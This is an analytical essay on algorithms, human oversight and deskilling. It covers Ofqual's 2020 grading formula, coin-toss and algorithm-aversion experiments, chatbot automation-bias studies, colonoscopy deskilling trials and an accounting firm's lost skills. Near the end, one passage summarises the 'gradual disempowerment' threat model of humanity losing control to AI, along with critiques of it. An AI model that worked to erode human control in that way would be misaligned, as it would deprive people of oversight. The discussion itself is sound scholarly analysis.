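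A reviewer may also have little left to decide, but that doesn't necessarily make her hold the system's designer more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone in ten critical situations, each with six possible responses. A support system left them all six or narrowed the choice to four, two or one. Those with one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with all six.

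One reply to Green is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several, such as giving people the dignity of dealing with a human being, or slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify the person's job, since someone hired to listen to an applicant needs different powers from someone hired to find mistakes. The demand is sensible, but by making it they concede much of Green's point about policies that simply require "a human".

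A second reply is that some reviewers could do the job well. A clerk with ten minutes and access to payslips would have caught the false debt in the Robodebt example, because she would have had a fact that the formula lacked. American judges usually did worse when they overrode a score, but they were predicting the future, which is much harder than looking up someone's past earnings. Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer can check the answer against something other than her own impression.

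Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the tool suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to win public approval. This would have forced someone to test income averaging on real cases, and a few hundred would have been enough to expose its errors. But an agency that ignores legal advice can also write a favourable report on its own algorithm, so the proposal depends on someone outside the agency having the power to reject the algorithm.

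## What makes people accept a decision that nobody deliberated over?

Green's proposal also depends on public approval, and the public does not always favor the most accurate method. Theodore Porter, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes numerical objectivity as using rules to "confine and tame the personal and subjective". In *Trust in Numbers* (1995) he argues that officials and professionals turn to fixed rules mainly when outsiders distrust them, whether or not the rules give better answers. Those who are trusted enough can keep using their own judgment.

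### Experts who refused a rule

One of Porter's cases concerns Victorian insurance companies that collected premiums and then failed, leaving claims unpaid. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), a blog post about the book, describes how a parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell whether a company was sound. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms replied that no fixed procedure could do it, because soundness depended on judgment and discretion, and that uniform rules might only produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell had told an earlier committee he feared that a post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university who knew nothing about the business.

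Unlike the actuaries, the US Army Corps of Engineers lacked the standing to resist a rule. Under political pressure, it had to show that the benefits of each dam or reservoir would exceed the costs. This requirement settled fewer disputes than it seemed to, because people still argued about what counted as a benefit and the figures changed with the politics.

A historian could object that Porter took most of his cases from fields under political pressure, where pressure was bound to look like the cause. Credit scoring fits his thesis only in part. Lenders first bought scorecards to reduce losses and control their branch staff, long before Congress took an interest, though the later fear of lawsuits fits the thesis much better. The actuaries' testimony was also self-interested, since a rule that any clerk could apply would have made their judgment less valuable. Even if distrust explains why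 people adopt a formula, the formula may still be more accurate than the experts it replaces.

### Calling a coin fair and refusing to toss it

People often object to deciding by coin toss, even though a coin can't favor anyone, so distrust of human decision-makers can't be all that matters. A New York City judge once tossed a coin to decide whether a man should spend 20 or 30 days in jail, and received an official censure for it. His critics objected that the toss offended society's commitment to rationality, not that the sentence was wrong.

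Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, studied this reluctance in ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the main one, a car crash has critically injured a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has one intensive care place. The man caused the crash, but he has longer to live. Some students judged whether the arguments for one patient were stronger or the two sides were equal. Others said what the doctors should do, and could choose to toss a coin. Keren and Teigen used the same design for other decisions:

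| Decision | Judged the two sides equal (per cent) | Would toss a coin (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intensive care place | 59 | 17 |
| The same, asking what is fairest | 76 | 36 |
| Who gets a kidney | 53 | 26 |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42 | 30 |
| Theatre or concert | 42 | 52 |

Different students answered the two questions, so the table doesn't show individuals contradicting themselves. But Keren and Teigen randomly assigned students to the questions in the main experiment, and the gap there is far too big to be due to chance. The differences for the article and the evening out were small enough to be due to chance.

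Most of the students refused to toss the coin, which left the two patients with unequal chances. Of the 58 students who had to choose, 31 would have saved the man, 17 the woman, and 10 would have tossed. If one of these students, picked at random, had been the doctor on duty, the man's chance of getting the place would have been (31 + 5)/58, or about 62 per cent, and the woman's about 38 per cent.

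The students seem to have objected to settling a matter of life and death by any visible random method. They didn't think the coin was an unfair way to choose at random. When another group compared four random methods, including drawing a name and leaving it to a nurse, more people ranked the coin fairest than any other method.

Several things made the coin toss more acceptable. When the story stressed that neither doctor would give way, 48 per cent of students chose to toss, compared with 23 per cent without that detail. Asking whether anyone had a better idea raised the figure to 40 per cent. Wording mattered even more. Only 30 per cent would "toss a coin", but 67 per cent would use "a random device" and 78 per cent would give both patients "an equal chance", which a coin toss does. Officials who win approval for a lottery in principle therefore cannot assume that people will accept the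 draw.

Making the two patients alike made a coin toss more acceptable to students only when they could compare the two stories. Students who first read about two middle-aged women rated the toss about 3 out of 10 for acceptability, no higher than the rating for the man and the older woman in the original story. Students who read about the two women after the original story rated it 5.5.

Students also rated a coin toss higher when the person deciding might be biased. In the kidney case, they gave it 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient and 5.5 when one of them was his distant relative. This supports Stone's view that a lottery is useful for keeping bad reasons out, and Porter's thesis would also predict it. Even then, students rated the coin no higher than letting the doctor choose.

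These emergencies were imaginary, and the result affected nobody. Applications for the British Academy's small grants rose after it introduced a lottery, which suggests that people will accept a real draw when the stakes are moderate and someone has first checked that every entrant deserves to be in it.

### Trusting a formula until it makes a mistake

A formula at least uses facts about the case, but people can turn against it too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done from eight facts in the students' applications. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's next ten predictions or their own, at a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth.

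Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on their own predictions. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

The payments help explain why. A model that earns $1.78 from ten predictions is close enough to earn money on fewer than two of them, so a participant would have seen it miss about 12 times in 15 practice rounds. People missed even more often, but seeing their own mistakes hardly affected their confidence in themselves, while their confidence in the model clearly fell when they saw its mistakes.

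In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to have found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants estimated something in a picture, or forecast the popularity of songs or one person's attraction to another, and then received the advice.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the business-school study, participants who had seen no predictions were more confident in the model (3.0 on a five-point scale) than in themselves (2.7). People may well trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate, so people seem to trust themselves more than strangers.

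Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The Victorian actuaries may have been right about their own trade, but an expert's confidence that no rule could match her judgment is poor evidence that she is right.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers even slightly. Unrestricted overrides made predictions worse in most of the studies of managers and judges, so an organization would do well to keep the permitted changes small.

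These experiments are now partly of historical interest, because they tested attitudes to statistical models and unseen "algorithms" before most people had used a chatbot. *In praise of computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people divided about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. These findings suggest that neither aversion to algorithms nor appreciation of them describes people in general.

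### The A-level grades of 2020

In August 2020 a formula determined the results of most English school-leavers, and the government abandoned it within days. The government had cancelled that summer's A levels, the exams on which universities base their offers, because of the coronavirus. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject.

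Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the exam regulator's account of what it did next, says the teachers had been too generous. Their grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9. Most teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day, but every year some students have a bad one. Schools also differed in how generous they were, which Ofqual thought unfair to students whose teachers had been strict.

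Ofqual therefore used a school's past results to decide how many of each grade it could award in a subject, and the teachers' ranking to decide who got them. Its own example is a school where 89 students had taken a subject over three years. The last column applies their results to an invented class of 30, assuming the new students are as able as the old ones:

| Grade | Students in 2017–2019 | Places in a class of 30 |
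|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 2 |
| A | 11 | 4 |
| B | 21 | 7 |
| C | 28 | 9 |
| D | 13 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 2 |
| Fail | 4 | 1 |

The student the teacher ranks third gets an A, however good she is, and the student ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass. Teachers across England expected 0.3 per cent of entries to fail, but the final figure was 1.8 per cent.

The formula also allowed for a stronger or weaker year group. In another of Ofqual's examples, 78.6 per cent of students from the top tenth in their exams at 16 later get an A or A* in the subject, compared with 44.8 per cent of those from the next tenth. If the new class had five more students from the top tenth than usual and five fewer from the next, it could expect

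5 × (0.786 − 0.448) ≈ 1.7

more grades of A or above. These went to whoever ranked highest, because a student's own results at 16 did not fix her grade.

Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It worked out an average, n, of a school's present and past entries in the subject. If n was below 5, the students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the formula counted. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of

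(15 − n) / 10

so with an average of 9 they counted for 60 per cent and the formula for 40.

This was statistically sensible, but it meant that students in small classes benefited more from their teachers' generous grading. The share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin, which few students take, and 0.4 points above it in mathematics. Ofqual could have lowered grades in larger classes to keep the national totals level, but decided that this would be unfair to those students. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A and above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which tend to have smaller classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

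The process lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had submitted (about 281,000), left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but more than a thousand were by three or more. Even so, the share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than the year before.

Students protested. FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports that ministers made a late promise to allow appeals based on mock exams, which would have given about 85 per cent of students their teachers' grades anyway, after a long delay. By the Sunday evening after results day, Ofqual thought awarding the teachers' grades was the "only way out". The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’* reports that students could then keep whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the formula's.

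### Which source of legitimacy failed?

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee that it had been a "fundamental mistake" to think people would ever accept grades produced in this way. In a written statement quoted in Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, he said that a better algorithm would not have made the results significantly more acceptable. He had an obvious reason to say so, but events elsewhere in the UK give his claim some support. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models that summer, and all three reissued grades based on the teachers' assessments. All four models relied on schools' past results, though, so their failure can't show that people would have rejected every possible formula.

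The formula's inaccuracy does not seem to have been the main problem. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, it came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 subjects. That test was generous, because a one-grade error can lose someone a university place and because it assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly. Even so, protesters knew how the formula had affected them, but few could have known how often it was wrong.

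The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of all four UK countries, names the perception that the grading had disadvantaged poorer students as a key cause. The regulators had checked the gaps between groups and found that they had not widened since earlier years. But moderation reduced the share of the poorest students with a C or better by 10.42 percentage points from the teachers' grades, compared with 8.34 for the best-off, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020). At A and A*, the better-off students lost more, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020). Ofqual had aimed to keep the gaps between groups from growing, which did little for a gifted student at a school with poor results.

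The review also found that the regulators had explained too little about the models' limits, and that hardly anyone had looked at individual results before they were released. More openness would have helped, but students would also have learned earlier that strangers' results would limit their own.

That seems to be what people could not accept. Exams disappoint many students every year, and examiners use statistics to set grade boundaries in ordinary years too. But a student who does badly in an exam has written the answers herself. In 2020 she might have done nothing to earn the lower grade, and she could have done nothing to avoid it. She could also see the grade her teacher had given her, so she knew exactly how much she had lost, and the government had the teachers' grades ready to use instead.

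Porter's thesis helps explain why an impartial rule didn't protect Ofqual. A rule reassures people who distrust the expert it replaces, as the coin did when the doctor had a relative on the waiting list. In Ofqual's case, the regulator distrusted the teachers' grades, but most families didn't. When exams were cancelled again in 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms".

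People accepted the teachers' grades, but that doesn't prove the grades were fair. Suppose two equally good students attend different schools, and one teacher predicts how students would do on a good day while the other predicts how they would do on a typical one. The first student gets an A and the second a B, and neither is likely to find out why. A procedure can be popular because its unfairness is hard to see, as when Darius's rivals accepted the rigged horse contest that made him king. The protests alone don't prove that the formula was unfair either, because protesters had seen their own losses but not the over-generous grades it had stopped others from getting.

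### Are people owed reasons?

Whether a decision deserves acceptance depends partly on what the losers are entitled to, and one view is that they are entitled to reasons. Someone who refuses a person a university place or keeps him in jail is exercising power over him. If the person is told the reasons, he can check whether they are true and relevant, and argue if they aren't. Without them he can only submit, and he is treated as something to be sorted. On this view he has been wronged even if the decision was correct, which is roughly what the New York judge's critics believed. The English judge Lord Hewart made a related point in 1924, when he said that justice must not only be done but be seen to be done.

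The reply is that reasons are easy to supply and may have little to do with the outcome. If one judge would release a man and another would jail him, both can give reasons, but his freedom depends on which judge is on duty. A fixed rule would at least treat him like everyone else with the same record. Keren and Teigen quote Elster's harsher version, that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason". A doctor who can't tell which patient has the better claim, but looks for a reason anyway, will give some minor fact too much weight.

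Both sides have a point, because people can give reasons for a procedure as well as for a result. Like the college's admissions officer, a doctor who tosses a coin between two patients can explain why she tossed it but not why one of them lost, and she isn't hiding a reason from him. But whoever decides owes people more of an explanation when facts about them bear on the decision. A student's coursework and mock exams are evidence of her ability, so telling her that the formula treated every school alike doesn't answer her complaint that it left out her own work.

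Ofqual defended its method as "fairness through equity of treatment", and it did apply the same rules to every school. But because those rules allocated grades according to each school's record, they could treat equally good students at different schools differently. In the example school, which had two A* places in a class of 30, the student ranked third got an A. An equally good student ranked third at a school whose record gave it six A* places got an A*.

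## Does human judgment weaken when advice is always at hand?

England could drop its grading formula within days because it could use the teachers' grades instead. An organization that has relied on a device for years may have no such alternative. The fear that AI will weaken human judgment covers three separate problems. People may follow advice that is wrong. They may do a task worse once the advice is gone, because they have stopped practising. And an institution may lose the staff and routines it would need to decide without the device.

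A short experiment with a faulty chatbot can test whether people follow wrong advice, but showing that they have lost a skill requires comparing their unaided work before and after a period of using the aid. An institution may discover what it has lost only when the device breaks or somebody takes it away. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits after the bail law, so they had evidently kept their own way of deciding. Mortgage lenders that stopped questioning borrowers gave up information that credit scores did not contain.

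### Following wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"…* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked these questions because their chatbot, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Everyone was free to say "I don't know", and some people could also see the chatbot's answer. In some groups, people earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These are the results of the last two experiments, in per cent of questions:

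| Chatbot's advice | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| On request | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Shown automatically | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Shown automatically | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5 per cent of the answers right without the chatbot and 9.2 per cent with it. At least 18 answers in every 100 would therefore have been right without the chatbot but were not right with it, so it did more than lead people to guess when they knew nothing. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rating rose with the chatbot from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

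When a right answer wins ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, answering pays on average only if a person is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the second row of the table, people with the chatbot were right 16 per cent of the time and wrong 76 per cent of the time, so they lost an average of 6 cents a question. People without it were right 27 per cent of the time and wrong 32 per cent, and lost an average of half a cent.

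Much of this behaviour was still reasonable. Someone who never noticed the uniforms, and who usually gets good answers from chatbots, had no particular reason to doubt this one. Even the high confidence would make sense in a person who expected a chatbot to be right three times out of four. Automation bias describes only those who remembered the film and gave up their own answer. The experiments show that people can't easily recognize a bad answer, but not that they trust chatbots too much in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the model failed. Three stronger models they tried were often right on all but the hardest question.

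Reasoning puzzles are a better test because people can check the answers themselves. Suppose a cup and saucer cost $11 together, and the cup costs $10 more than the saucer. The saucer costs 50 cents, though the tempting answer is $1, which would make the cup $11 and the pair $12. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven such puzzles. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

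In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, although they consulted it only a little more than half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it in about 80 per cent of cases. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer without scrutiny instead of using it to aid one's own reasoning.

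The 80 per cent overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that people find tempting anyway, and those without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Having the AI also helped on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. If it is right in a share q of cases and people go on treating it in the same way, they will solve

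31.5 + 39.5q

per cent of the puzzles. That equals the unaided 45.8 per cent when q is about 0.36, so the AI would have had to be wrong nearly two thirds of the time before people were better off without it.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. These people rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In the film experiments, people who were offered money but no feedback asked the chatbot for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still rarely said "I don't know".

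People haven't lost their judgment if an incentive of a few cents can partly restore it. Neither set of experiments found, or looked for, a lasting loss. Both suggest that people will check an AI advisor more carefully when they soon learn of any mistakes and bear the consequences. Most officials, like the Illinois parole board, don't get such feedback.

### Does a skill fade? The colonoscopy studies

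In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy late in 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on and off automatically from day to day, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The share of these examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).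 At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI and grew less motivated and focused without it. In an earlier laboratory study, doctors moved their eyes around the screen less when they had AI support, as if they were waiting for the marks to appear. But Budzyń's study had no comparison centre that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate.

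The supply of patients changed when Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

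Another explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7 per cent, and by much less at the two centres where it started lowest.

The most puzzling result is that doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, lower than their unaided rate in the autumn. A review of 20 trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so if the patients were similar and the doctors as attentive as before, it should have been around 36 per cent. The doctors may have become so passive that they did worse even with help. Or the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation,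 and add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favorable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If a machine reliably spots growths, doctors may sensibly spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. This might be true, but the study by Budzyń and his colleagues didn't measure whether the doctors did anything else better. In their reply, they described it as generating hypotheses rather than giving a definitive result.

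A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors lose the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it and after it was gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.) They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

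| Doctors | Before AI (per cent) | With AI (per cent) | After AI (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They seem to have kept some of the gain afterwards, but that remaining gain almost disappears after adjusting for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly at any stage, so Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting learning or loss of skill.

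The trial comes closer than the Polish study to testing for a lasting erosion of judgment. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse on days without AI while they are still using it on other days, and recover once it is withdrawn. However, the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the Polish one, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors' detection rate allows for a fall to roughly 23 per cent or a rise to roughly 31 per cent. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may hardly have relied on it, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skill.

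Other studies have found improvement. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so AI may not have caused the improvement. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than trainees who learned without it. The study included only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the difference.

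*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Doctors probably get less attentive on some days without AI, but nobody has yet shown that they lose the skill permanently.

### The accounting firm that forgot

Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of AccComp, the paper's name for a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Among other work, the firm tracked what clients' buildings, cars and machines were worth as they aged.

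This is harder than it sounds because tax rules and accounting rules reduce an asset's value at different speeds. Suppose a client buys a machine for €10,000. Its accounts spread the cost over ten years, at €1,000 a year, while the tax rules let it deduct 25 per cent of the remaining value each year, which is €2,500 in the first year and €1,875 in the second. After two years the client has deducted €4,375 for tax but only €2,000 in its accounts. An accountant has to record the €2,375 gap and keep adjusting it in later years. If nobody does so for several years, the source of the mismatch becomes hard to find.

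In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did all this automatically and produced a report that looked just like the official tax form. One accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely asked it to. When the tax agency had questions, they copied the program's suggested replies. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, one of whom admitted she often stopped listening during the training because the software already had the rules built in.

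In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system, which could not do these calculations. They did not realize how much the accountants depended on the old program. The employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the gaps between the tax and accounting values, because the accountants hadn't known the program had been doing this. AccComp had to call in consultants from the company that had sold it the old program.

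Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. People relied on the program because it saved work, and they stopped checking it because it made no mistakes. Without checking, they forgot how the work was done. Doing it by hand then looked even harder, so they relied on the program more. Managers saw faster work with no errors and had no reason to insist on training. A program that made a mistake every month would probably have kept the accountants in practice. More reliable AI may therefore not solve the problem, and explanations may not either, since people who see no errors have little reason to read them.

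The case is limited evidence because it concerns a single firm and relies on what people remembered in interviews. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before 2008. Two of the accountants had also joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the job. An institution can lose a skill this way without anyone forgetting it, because experienced people leave and newcomers never need to learn it.

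AccComp did recover. The accountants studied the old program's manual and records, worked through sample cases and took courses, which managers now made compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the program, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then automated some of the repetitive work again, but expected the whole team to understand it.

### Could a society lose control in the same way?

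AccComp could recover because others still had the skill it had lost. The tax agency could spot the errors, and the consultants could correct them. If all of them had relied on the same program, the errors might have gone on for years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) takes this kind of worry much further, arguing that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures through ordinary reliance on AI, without any sudden leap in its abilities or any attempt by AI systems to seize power.

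One argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. These people can strike, quit, refuse an order or take their money elsewhere, which gives them influence on top of their votes. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and that influence shrinks.

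Competition makes it hard to stop, because a company that keeps slower and more expensive human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Each company may therefore hand over more work to AI than its managers would like. The changes can also reinforce each other. If a few companies earn most of their money from AI, they can spend some of it lobbying against rules that would protect people's influence. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, as the program did at AccComp. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

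*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Social changes this large would probably cause interruptions, such as strikes, bans and lost elections. People have forced institutions to give up devices before. English students did it within days, but it took more than four years to stop Robodebt, whose victims were poorer and received their letters one by one.

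A second objection is that people can do less of the work without losing control. The owner of a restaurant chain may not know how to cook, but she can still close a branch or replace its manager. If AI systems faithfully carry out what people want, handing them the work could give people more control over the results. Kingsland's city manager, for example, could produce far more rules with ChatGPT. But the restaurant owner keeps control because she can taste the food, read the accounts and hire another cook. A person who can't judge the work, and has nobody else to give it to, has only nominal control. And if a company's AI faithfully serves the company, that does little to help the public.

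The argument is also hard to test. The evidence on lost skills covers 19 Polish doctors and the accountants at one firm, AccComp, and neither case shows anyone losing power over an institution. The claim about competition is the most convincing, since lenders adopted credit scores partly because rivals and loan buyers already used them. The claim that the loss would become permanent is much more speculative. AccComp's managers could reverse course once they saw the problem, and a country would have far more people watching for problems.

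### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people can no longer do long division, but this hardly matters because calculators are cheap, reliable and everywhere, and a second one can check the first. Checking a calculator's answer also takes much less skill than working it out by hand. If someone multiplies 48 by 21 and sees 10,080, she only has to know that 50 times 20 is 1,000 to realize that she pressed a wrong key. Schools could stop teaching long division with little loss, but students would still need to learn estimation to notice such slips.

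Rinta-Kahila and colleagues similarly see no problem when technology makes a skill truly obsolete, as typing has done to joined-up handwriting. They think losing a skill does harm when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for reports that they could not have recognized as wrong. Even without doing every calculation by hand, they needed to know that the two sets of values differed and that somebody had to record the difference.

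Colonoscopy is a harder case, because the doctor checks for growths the AI has missed by looking for them herself, and she may be losing that skill. Nobody else is likely to notice a missed adenoma until it has become a cancer. One expert, commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, described one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". That is a fair reply if the AI and the doctor together find more than the doctor used to find alone. The expert added that, on the other side, a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

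To keep doctors in practice, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The drawback is that doctors find fewer adenomas while the AI is off. In an example with rounded, partly invented figures, doctors find adenomas in 36 per cent of patients with AI and 28 per cent without it, but the second figure would fall to 22 per cent if they never practised without AI.

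- **Practice on one day in ten:** the clinic finds adenomas in 8 percentage points fewer patients on those days, which comes to 8 missed patients in every 1,000.
- **No practice:** if the AI breaks down on one day in a hundred, the clinic finds adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients on those days than practised doctors would, or 0.6 in every 1,000.

If the practice days only prepared doctors for breakdowns, they would therefore lead to more missed adenomas than they prevented. They are worthwhile only if they also make doctors better at catching what the AI misses on the other nine days. To make up the difference, doctors would have to raise the share of patients in whom they find adenomas by about 0.8 percentage points on those nine days. Nobody knows whether they would, but a clinic that kept the separate records could find out. The letter also suggests practising in simulations,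 which would not put patients at risk of missed adenomas.
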